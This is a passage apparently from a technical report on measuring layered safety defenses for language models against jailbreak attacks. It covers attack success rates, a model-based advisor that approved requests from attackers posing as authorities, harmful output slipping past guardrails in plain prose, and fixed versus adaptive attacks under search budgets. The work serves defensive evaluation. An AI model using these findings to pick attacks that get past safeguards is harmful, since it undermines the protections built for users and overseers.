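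They suggest that the guardrails act mainly on structured output, such as action requests and citations of procedures, and that Claude more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not catch. They call this mechanism plausible but did not test it separately.

The advisor may explain more of the difference. When the model was GPT, the guardrails lowered ASR by an average of 13.9 points with the advisor and 0 points without it. One of the ten layers is a veto channel for the advisor, so it does nothing without an advisor. In the logs, the advisor running on Claude approved many requests from attackers posing as authorities, while the advisor running on GPT vetoed the same requests. The experiment changed the model for the operators and the advisor together. Running Claude operators with a GPT advisor, and GPT operators with a Claude advisor, would show which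 change mattered.

A component that runs on a language model involves two models, the one it protects and the one it runs on. A developer who upgrades both at once cannot tell how much each upgrade contributed to the result.

Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Claude had a lower ASR than GPT in the replay, 8.7% against 11.4%. In the main experiment, where the attacker wrote new messages for each model, GPT had been safer by 14 points. The two models differed by only four sessions in the replay, so the reversal could be chance. The filtered recordings also left out the condition in which the two models had differed most. Even so, a recorded attack cannot adapt to the model being tested, and some of the recordings came from attacks on a different system.

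### The attacker as a factor

A fixed attack set measures what a component contributes against those attacks. An attacker who adapts can choose a different method for each configuration, so the comparison is between the best attack on one system and the best attack on another. Suppose there are two styles of attack, and 80% of a fixed test set uses the first:

| Configuration | ASR, style 1 | ASR, style 2 | ASR, fixed set | ASR, best style |
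|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No defense** | 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| **Filter A** | 0% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| **Filter B** | 25% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| **Both** | 0% | 20% | 4% | 20% |

Against the fixed set, filter A alone cuts 40 points and filter B alone cuts 24. Against an adaptive attacker, who picks the better style, A cuts 10 points and B cuts 25. The losses from removing each filter from the full stack also reverse order, from 20 points for A and 4 for B on the fixed set to 5 and 20 against the adaptive attacker.

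By replaying old attacks, the team can separate a defense's effect on those attacks from the attacker's gain by adapting. Suppose the best attack on the undefended system uses style 1, and filter A reduces its success from 50% to 0%. If the attacker then switches to style 2 and succeeds 40% of the time, changing method has recovered 40 of the 50 points.

#### Search effort

A search for the best attack may miss it, so an adaptive ASR also depends on how thorough the search was. Luo and Han allowed every attack in a category the same number of queries and counted a harmful goal as reached if any attempt worked. Against Vicuna, an older open model, plain requests with no jailbreak reached 58% of goals within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. More attempts also make a component's effect look smaller. If a safeguard cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one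 success in 36 independent attempts falls only from 98% to 84%.

Configurations therefore need equal search budgets, and the report should state how large those budgets were. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers sent 695,000 queries to the rebuilt earlier system and 198,000 to the production version. Dividing vulnerabilities by queries adjusts for this difference only roughly, because the first thousand queries may uncover more vulnerabilities than the last thousand.

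The results also depend on which system the attackers targeted. Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of their prototype on prompts from people who had attacked the complete system. An improved version did even better on those prompts, but nobody had yet tried to defeat it, and the researchers warn that the result may not be representative. Luo and Han instead chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, so they could have missed some that defeat a particular safeguard.

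#### Fixed, varied and re-optimized attacks

Fixed attacks suit small engineering choices and automatic tests after code changes, because they take few resources to run and the team can pair the results. They are also best for finding out how components interact, because the input stays the same when the configuration changes. Anthropic's developers sensibly used stored attacks for the many small probe ablations and fresh human attackers for the four complete systems.

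To vary the attacks, the team can treat attack type as another factor and report results for each type separately. This helps when a component might detect only certain wordings, as in Maiorano's paraphrase test, or when different safeguards might look best under different search methods, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found. The team should include some attacks that nobody used to develop the components.

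The team needs to re-optimize attacks when a decision depends on how well the stack will withstand an attacker who can study it. Before retiring a layer, for example, the team should run several independent attack searches with the layer in place and several without it, giving each search the same budget and setting both stacks to the same false refusal rate. It should then test every resulting attack on both stacks. If attacks found against one stack work just as well on the other, the layer makes little difference to them. If they fail on the other stack but a new search there succeeds equally often, the layer changes which attacks work without making attackers less likely to succeed.
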